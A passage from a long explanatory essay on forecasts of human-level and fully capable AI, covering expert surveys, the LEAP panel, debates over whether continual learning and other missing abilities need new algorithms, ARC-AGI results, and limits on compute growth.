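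The 2023 survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the HLMI date less than it seems to, because 19 years is the median for a single area, while HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, including the slowest. On the other hand, the calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it.

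Asked what would follow HLMI, the survey's median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Such an AI would more than meet the ability requirement of FAOL. Thirty years after the 2023 survey's median date for HLMI is 2077, almost four decades before the median date for FAOL, 2116. The answers are inconsistent, because researchers expect something more demanding than FAOL to follow HLMI much sooner than their FAOL dates imply.

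The answer about the years after HLMI is more useful than the 56-year gap for estimating the time between ordinary and exceptional ability, because respondents had to think about elapsed time. It still doesn't give the interval between human-level AI and full human capability, because HLMI already includes the tasks of exceptional people. The thirty years therefore start late in that interval or after it ends.

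### How the wording changes the dates

The surveys also vary how they ask for a date: half the respondents name years and the other half give probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any curve fitting:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 70 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

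Respondents asked for probabilities again put a 50% chance of HLMI about twice as far away as those asked for years. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043, while only about 15% of those asked for years gave a later date for a 50% chance.

Both effects are large enough to change a reader's impression of the survey. Someone who quotes only one group could accurately report either even odds of HLMI by about 2043, from those who named years, or a 10% chance of FAOL by 2073, from those who gave probabilities. AI researchers gave both sets of answers in the same month.

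Individuals disagree just as widely. Among people who named a year for even odds on FAOL, the 15th percentile was 20 years away and the 85th was 200. Many answers were round numbers, which seem more like ways of saying "a long time" than the results of a calculation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that the median answers in 2016 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years.

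### One date from both questions

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are best treated as two wordings of one question, and pools the 2023 answers to both with equal weight. The pooled median is 2073:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

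(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 results from the original averaging method, in which Grace and colleagues take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. If a fifth of respondents gave FAOL no chance at all, the mean could never rise above 80%, even if everyone else were certain. The actual answers come close to this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. A median of 2116 therefore reflects a balance between two groups, and few researchers would give it as their own forecast.

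Adamczewski instead takes the median probability for each year. If five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 80% and 95% by some year, the mean is about 37% and the median is 5%. The median is lower than the mean in early years and higher in later ones, so the pooled curve climbs more steeply. This makes the group appear more certain, even though no individual forecast has changed. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that taking the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points, which hardly changes the result.

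He pools the questions partly because readers quote them selectively. He checked twenty academic articles that cited the survey, and seven gave a date for one or both milestones. Six of those seven gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later FAOL date. He would rather report a range than a single year, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range leaves out much of the disagreement, since a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

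If Adamczewski is right that the questions mean the same thing, the surveys show great uncertainty about a single milestone, with a median well after 2050, and provide no evidence of a long interval between two milestones. If respondents asked about FAOL had something harder in mind than those asked about HLMI, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and is not a useful estimate for either.

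### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel, known as LEAP, that meets some of the objections to one-off surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

LEAP's definition of AGI falls between human-level AI and full human capability. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so it doesn't rise as professionals start using better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds that the system may cost no more than five times as much to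 run as equivalent human labour. This cost requirement is easier to meet than the one for the surveys' HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people.

In June 2026 the institute reported these median forecasts:

| Group | Chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | Median year if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

The experts' quartiles, also on the condition that it happens before 2100, were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's view.

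The question concerns what panellists will agree on, which can differ from what is true. If most panellists were slow to recognise a qualifying system, the forecast date would fall after the system's arrival. For another question of this type, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented forecasts of what panellists would say about AI progress in 2030 as if they were the probability of that progress. The institute corrected this after the blogger titotal criticised it. According to the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that a "rapid" scenario best matches events. An expert could expect 23% of panellists to say so while giving the scenario almost no chance.

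LEAP's experts also expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% success by 2030. They therefore expect about twenty years to pass between that milestone and AGI. Even at METR's older, slower doubling time of about 207 days, task length would double some 35 times in twenty years, from eight hours to tens of millions of years. The panel must either expect the trend to slow drastically or think that most of what professionals do lies outside the benchmark. They have reason to check the first assumption, because Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts had underestimated recent progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

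### Erdil's case for about 2045

Surveys give dates with little reasoning, but Ege Erdil explained his forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a 2025 article for a newsletter of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. He expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years. Remote work means any job a person can do through a computer, so his milestone excludes physical jobs but includes much of what exceptional scientists and writers do. It is closer to full human capability than to human-level AI.

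Erdil's case begins with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, but almost no time to refine algebra. People notice the effort algebra takes but hardly notice the skill they use to keep track of a long project or see that something on a screen looks wrong. They are therefore too impressed when AI solves difficult mathematics problems. On this view, such results are little evidence of how close AI is to doing an ordinary office job.

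In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that training compute had grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, and that the field had gained a handful of major abilities in return, such as expert game playing, fluent language and step-by-step reasoning. If each remaining ability requires a similar increase in compute, AI will need several more such increases to reach the full range of human abilities.

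The supply of compute cannot keep growing at its recent speed, because chips, electricity and money become harder to find in larger amounts. Slower growth would push the dates back. A hundredfold increase in training compute takes a little over three years if compute quadruples every year, but more than eleven if growth slows to 50% a year. Three such increases in a row would take ten years at the first rate and thirty-four at the second.

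AI could still shorten the wait by doing the research itself. Erdil doubts this would help enough, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A laboratory with a million automated researchers but no more chips than before would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

The weakest step is the inference from past abilities to future ones. Nobody has an agreed list of major abilities, and counting them differently would change the estimate of the compute needed for the next one. The number of abilities AI still lacks is equally uncertain. If Legg is right that continual learning mainly needs a change of design, developers might achieve it before compute growth slows, and the slowdown would hardly matter.

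Events since 2025 have counted against parts of the argument. Erdil thought AI lacked several abilities, including staying on track through a long task, and METR's 50% time horizon has since risen from under four hours to at least sixteen. He can reply, as Naam does, that automatically scored tasks leave out much of real work. METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, also suggests that scarce compute limits automated research less than he supposed. But even a doubling is far less than the explosive acceleration he argued against.

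In the same year, Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to fully automate the economy, with Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. He is not sceptical about automation itself, but he disagrees with Kokotajlo about how much is left to do and how fast the necessary resources can grow.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect the transformation to take decades, but their reasons have little to do with compute. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy profoundly but gradually. They don't give a date for human-level AI. In a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will trigger sudden economic effects.

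They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption as separate processes. Better methods can appear within months, but turning one into a product that works in a hospital or a bank takes longer. Adoption takes longer still because people and organisations have to change how they work. Faster progress in methods therefore doesn't speed up economic change by the same amount.

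Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The large gains came only once they redesigned their factories around the production line. For AI, the essay cites a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed about two thirds of the cases. Failures like this give organisations good reason to be slow to let AI make dangerous decisions.

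Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is compatible with an early date for either milestone, since both milestones depend on what AI can do, not on how soon employers use it. Someone can therefore agree with them about adoption and with Legg about capability.

Slow adoption could also delay capability itself. Much of the knowledge that people use at work isn't written down, so AI cannot learn it from text. A system has to learn it by doing the job, and organisations allow that only slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed years on real roads to find and fix rare failures, and could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer. If most occupations work this way, AI could reach human level on tasks that are easy to test decades before it is competent in every profession.

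How far this applies depends on how AI learns. A car company must collect much of its experience on public roads, whereas a programmer's mistakes usually show up in tests within minutes. An AI with good continual learning could also join an organisation like a new employee and pick up its unwritten knowledge in months, and copies of the system could share what each had learned. Electric motors required a new factory layout, but a system that could fill an existing job would require much less reorganisation. But a hospital would still need evidence that the system was safe, and more computing can't shorten the years needed to observe patient outcomes.

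Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people in some areas. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits anyone's accuracy. Such limits would constrain superintelligence, but they would not delay full human capability, which requires only that AI match the best people.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The five agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until systems became far more capable and general than they were then. They also agreed that if developers built such a system and deployed it soon, its effects would not be normal. They still disagreed mainly about whether anyone would build one soon, which depends on the abilities AI still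 lacks.

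## Whether the missing abilities need new algorithms

Forecasters largely agree about which abilities current AI lacks. They disagree about whether developers can add those abilities with more of the training they already do, or whether someone first has to find a new method. This matters for the dates because a company can plan when it will afford a larger training run, but not when someone will discover a new method.

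In the Y Combinator interview *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (April 2026), Demis Hassabis named continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and said he thought AGI would need all of them. Tom's Guide's account of the interview adds consistency, since systems that write sophisticated code still make basic logical mistakes. Others in the field would add learning from few examples, and Shane Legg would add visual reasoning.

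### Continual learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Training changes these numbers little by little. The developer freezes them before release, so later conversations don't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software around it has saved notes and added them to the conversation.

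Developers freeze the weights partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material ruins a model's performance on old material. This can happen because the same weights serve many skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw the problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that larger language models may be more prone to it. Freezing also makes a model safer, because users can't teach it bad habits and tests done before release stay valid.

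Developers can partly remedy the loss of old skills by mixing old examples in with the new ones. They can also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If one layer of a model has 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, low-rank adaptation might add the product of two narrow grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, and train only those 320,000 numbers. This saves computing resources and protects the old skills, but it suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

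Google researchers have tried changing the model's design. Their Titans system runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the small network updates its weights whenever the input differs from what it predicted. Their later Nested Learning method gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a test model built this way, beat ordinary models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The tests also didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

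Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is more hopeful. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used neurons so the network can still learn. He has a stake in the claim, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise argues that recent research has brought learning in the weights closer than most people assume.

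More training of the current kind can't directly provide continual learning, because it produces a better model whose weights are still frozen after training. It could make continual learning unnecessary if models became so good at using saved text that frozen weights no longer limited them.

### Lasting memory

During a session, a model can use any text in its context window. Several models have windows of one to two million tokens (words or parts of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. In his earlier interview with Patel, Legg compared the window to working memory and the weights to what the brain's cortex learns slowly over years. He said models lack the episodic memory in between, which lets a person hear a name once and recall it the next day. The brain uses a separate structure, the hippocampus, for this because storing particular facts immediately and learning general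 patterns slowly are different problems.

For now, developers make do with software that saves written notes as text files and inserts the ones that look relevant. This software can insert irrelevant notes. In an example from Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, Claude answers a question about fruit flies and then explains how it bears on the user's job search. Summaries can also omit important details. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described how Claude Code would undo an improvement that he and the system had worked out together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong.

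A long enough context window might remove the need for summaries. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Six months in a job is roughly 1,000 working hours, or about two million words, which is only a little more than the largest windows hold. But pictures, video and the model's own reasoning take up much more room, and models often perform worse on very long contexts.

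Patel has another objection, which longer context windows don't resolve. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. A window that keeps every word doesn't compress anything. He also points out that AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that their models currently learn almost nothing from that work.

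### Learning from few examples

A person who encounters 2,000 words an hour will have taken in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because it leaves out everything a child sees and touches and what evolution has built into the brain. Still, Dwarkesh Podcast gives a second comparison that these omissions don't fully explain. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained by reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

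Developers make up for this with data. They pay experts in each field to write examples and marking schemes, and they build practice environments for particular skills. They can reply that a model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions, so waste in training hardly matters. On this view, the important measure is how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has improved.

The reply works for skills that many users share, but less well for knowledge specific to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that another laboratory will prepare its slides differently, and that no one will build a training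 programme for every such task. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* judges that learning from few examples will probably require new paradigms.

### Consistent reasoning

Current models reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. But Francesca Rossi, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks".

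Small improvements in reliability can have large effects on long tasks. If a single error ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A model that notices and corrects its own errors does better still. More training could therefore make an unreliable reasoner dependable without any new idea.

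In December 2025 Patel doubted that this would be affordable. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that developers would need about a million times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. METR's time horizons rose over the following months, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate, although developers may have achieved some of the rise by other means. Reliability in fields without checkable answers is less certain. Pathways AI describes current models as having "sub-intern level judgement" in many areas, even within software engineering.

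### Visual and spatial reasoning

A model typically processes a picture by cutting it into small patches, turning each patch into a list of numbers, and handling these lists much as it handles words. Its training data contains far less good visual material than text, and video fills the context window quickly. According to The Decoder, an AAAI panel found that AI systems still lack a deeper understanding of physical reality despite their advances in image processing.

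Of the five abilities, this looks the least likely to need a new algorithm. A graphics program can generate endless scenes with known sizes and distances, so a developer can produce practice problems and check the answers automatically. Continual learning looks the most likely to need one, because under the present method a model stops learning at release by design.

### The case that a new idea is required

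Yann LeCun, who won computer science's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the most sweeping objection. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, before he left Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He favours systems that learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of an action before taking it. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that AI needs a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026). Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path".

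Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they carry over less of what they learn to unfamiliar situations. He divides the recent history of AI into an age of research that lasted until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks the field has now returned to research with much bigger computers.

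Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told the same podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He said the remaining problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". According to Transformer, he expects a major change in the algorithms for language models and thinks continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. Karpathy and Sutskever gave these interviews before the large test results of 2026.

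Hassabis thinks much less is missing than LeCun does. He told Fortune's audience at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but in the interview that The AI Corner quotes, he said he couldn't imagine the present approach being a dead end. He said there might be "one or 2 things missing on top of what we already know works". By October he expected AGI in two or three years, so he evidently thinks someone will find the missing pieces soon.

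Patel's views have changed the most. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. That December he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also called it "super implausible" that automated researchers would discover the necessary algorithm while they lacked a child's learning abilities. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030 because he had come to believe that AI would soon automate AI research.

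Patel changed his date but not his account of what is missing. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics but couldn't be his video editor. Someone can therefore accept his account without accepting either a late date or his new one.

### The case that scale, reinforcement learning and external memory are enough

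Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known defender of this position. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked him in 2026 what developers were now scaling, and Amodei said he had the same hypothesis as in 2017. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists the seven things Amodei thinks matter, which do not include clever new algorithms: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and variety, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions that keep training stable. Amodei gives a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years.

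Developers plan to train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments. They hope this will produce general problem-solving habits, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Such a model would learn each new job from its context window. Amodei expects this learning to fall somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continued scaling will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

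Its supporters can point out that language processing researchers once had a list of supposedly fundamental problems, and larger models solved most of them. Patel grants this but notes that AI has also passed several tests that people once considered sufficient for AGI, including general understanding and reasoning, and still can't do most office jobs. Both observations are correct. Past progress is a good reason to doubt that any particular obstacle will last, but it gives little reason to think that researchers have identified all the obstacles.

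Patel's best evidence against the plan is how slowly AI learned to operate ordinary computer programs. A computer can easily check whether an order went through or a form arrived, so this skill should have improved as fast as programming. He attributes the difference to whether a skill is "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can get around this by building imitation websites, but nobody can build an imitation election or rerun the first ten years of a company. Skills like these need a model that can learn from a few slow and ambiguous experiences, unless general problem-solving ability carries over to them.

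Patel takes a remark by Amodei as a sign that what a model learns in training doesn't carry over so easily to other tasks. Amodei was explaining why models get worse with long contexts, and said that developers may train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel wonders how training on office tasks could prepare a model to build a business if training on short contexts doesn't even prepare it for long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, which could describe an ordinary engineering problem that longer training runs will fix.

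The companies' behaviour is ambiguous evidence too. They pay to teach their models skills such as using Excel, and Patel argued in 2025 that a developer who expected a human-like learner soon wouldn't do this. But even if every copy of a model could learn, teaching a common skill once would be cheaper than having each copy learn it separately.

Some optimists made predictions that can be checked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. By late November that looked unlikely, given what Patel said about GPT-6 and what Pathways AI wrote about memory consisting of text files. But the prediction failed on continual learning in the weights, which Lambert argues models can do without.

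### The ARC-AGI results

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before, so they bear directly on this dispute. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that have no instructions, though people can solve all of them. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

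| Test | Date | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

These results count against the strongest claims about the limits of language models. In early 2025, it was reasonable to think they couldn't infer an unfamiliar rule from three or four examples. Fourteen months later, they did so nine times out of ten. No company announced a replacement for the language model during those months, but companies keep many of their methods secret, so new ideas may have contributed.

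The scores may also exaggerate the general ability. Once a test is public, developers can create thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, and grid puzzles and small games are especially easy to practice this way. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for, but models were doing well on it after about half a year. The results are also weak evidence about visual reasoning, because models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers.

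The last two rows of the table both describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses for every company's models. The model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's context-management features, which control what information stays available to the model as a game goes on. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing companies.

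OpenAI didn't retrain the model between the two scores. The model could already work out the rules of these games, and most of the points it lost under the standard software came from poor handling of information it had gathered. This supports Amodei and Lambert, since better memory outside the model almost closed the gap with people.

The result doesn't show that outside memory can replace continual learning on the job. Games in this test are short and have fixed rules. The model finds out quickly whether an action helped, and most of what it has to remember is easy to write down. Patel's video editor, by contrast, spends six months learning what his audience likes, from slow and conflicting evidence, much of which would be hard to put into a note. The model also keeps none of the skill when a game ends, because its weights don't change.

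Patel proposes measuring general progress by how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and said in late November that people are still much faster. That seems hard to reconcile with the 99.9% figure, unless he means full-length commercial games. Ege Erdil apparently thinks AI can't yet beat all of those, since *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, by 2027. A long game that nobody had prepared the model for would test lasting memory much better than ARC-AGI-3 does.

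### What researchers believe

In March 2025 the AAAI published a report by 24 experienced researchers together with a survey of 475 people. TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

The survey is a poor guide to opinion today because the panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason step by step were new and had made little progress on ARC-AGI-2. Its question is also ambiguous. Amodei's plan relies on reinforcement learning and external memory as well as more computing power and data, so a respondent could agree with his plan and still answer "unlikely".

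The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the results, gives these answers to the question of what AGI requires:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A fundamental discovery is needed | 52.4% |
| Current methods may be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

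With 103 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result of 52.4% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 43% to 62%. This sample probably wasn't random. Anyone who had contributed to a paper or preprint on AI could qualify, 43.7% of respondents were in Europe, and only 21.4% were in North America, where most of the leading companies are. The two surveys also had different respondents and different questions, so they don't show that support for a new idea fell from 76% to 52%.

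The Cybernews poll is more useful on dates, because it suggests that some people, like Hassabis, think AGI needs a new idea but expect that idea soon. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the 103 respondents, 23 said that AGI already existed, another 45 expected it within five years, and 54 said that it needed a fundamental discovery. If none of those 54 were among the 23, at least 19 of them expected both the discovery and AGI within five years.

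### Why a needed discovery makes a date fragile

The date of a discovery is hard to predict even when the chance of making it each year is known. Suppose that each year brings a 7% chance that someone finds the missing method. The chance that nobody has found it after n years is then 0.93^n, which falls to one half after about ten years. That is the median wait, but a quarter of such waits end within 4 years and a quarter last more than 19. A forecaster would therefore have to give a 15-year range to cover the middle half of the possibilities.

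Nobody does know the yearly chance, and the dates depend heavily on it:

| Chance per year | A quarter of waits end within | Half end within | A quarter last longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 8 years | 19 years | 39 years |
| 7% | 4 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 14% | 2 years | 5 years | 9 years |

Forecasters can correct such guesses only slowly from experience. Ten years would pass without a discovery 70% of the time if the yearly chance were 3.5%, and still 22% of the time if it were 14%. A forecaster who says "ten years away" every year for a decade may therefore have had the odds right throughout.

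In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) tried to derive the chance from physical quantities. He argues that AI could match the human brain at any cognitive task with four things: as much computing power as the brain, as much total computation as the brain does by age 30, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks, but not the algorithm. Evolution found it with a search that took at most 10^45 arithmetic operations. AI developers had so far used perhaps 10^30, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45. If the algorithm is equally likely to be found within any of the 15, the chance of finding it by 2030 is 20%, or a little under 4% a year.

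Treating every factor of ten as equally likely reflects ignorance more than evidence, and Erdil halves the result to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can use more computing power to make up for a worse algorithm. He expects the first human-level systems to work that way. If he is right, whether AI needs a new algorithm depends on how much computing power is available, because more computing power reduces the size of the algorithmic advance required. His median date for full automation moved from about 2045 in the spring of 2025 to 2040 by November 2026.

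The wait depends on how many ideas are missing as well as the odds of finding each one. Hassabis speaks of one or two. If AI needs two discoveries and researchers look for both at once, with a 7% chance a year of making each, the median wait for both is 17 years, compared with 10 for one. Karpathy's three to five papers would take even longer at that rate, though a paper is presumably easier to produce than a fundamental discovery.

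A yearly chance also treats a discovery as a single event, which it may not be. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as learning from the context window did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn from the context window, and developers are still improving that ability. In late 2025 he thought a company would probably release something it called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. He points out that even simple ideas take time to work in practice. OpenAI needed about a year and a half after GPT-4 to release o1, its first model trained on problems with checkable answers, though the idea sounds straightforward. However, the yearly chance is probably rising, because far more people are looking for these methods, with far more money, than a few years ago, and AI may eventually do much of the searching.

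All this makes the date of human-level AI less certain, because human-level AI would need to learn on the job and remember what happened last month, as a typical person does. It doesn't necessarily lengthen the time between human-level AI and AI with the full range of human abilities, because AI's other abilities keep improving in the meantime.

That conclusion fails if exceptional work needs its own discovery, such as the search method that Legg thinks creativity requires. Researchers are already looking for it, and if it is as likely in any year as the discovery needed for human-level AI, there is about an even chance that it comes first and adds nothing to the interval. If researchers could start looking only after human-level AI arrived, the interval would be another wait of the kind in the table, with a median of ten years if the chance of discovery is 7% a year.

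## Whether algorithmic progress continues when compute growth slows

Developers have improved AI both by increasing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and by finding methods that achieve more with each operation. Forecasters call the improvement in methods "algorithmic progress" and multiply it by training compute to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold in a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

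Many forecasters treat the years around 2030 as a turning point because training compute can't keep growing this fast for much longer. How much the slowdown in compute delays the two milestones depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too.

### How long compute can keep growing

Training compute for the leading models has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Part of this growth came from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI estimates has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI also estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute growth would slow to a factor of about 3.4 a year.

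AI companies have also increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Spending on compute has grown by a factor of about 4 a year at Anthropic and about 3 at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

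OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the global supply for a while. If they started with 25%, and their combined compute grew fourfold each year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after about three years, in 2028. In practice they would run short sooner, because other companies want chips too.

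After that, compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Benjamin Todd examines this limit in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he updated in October 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. For years it could make more of them by making fewer phone chips, but AI chips now take up about half of its most advanced capacity. After AI chip production doubles once more, TSMC would need new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon.

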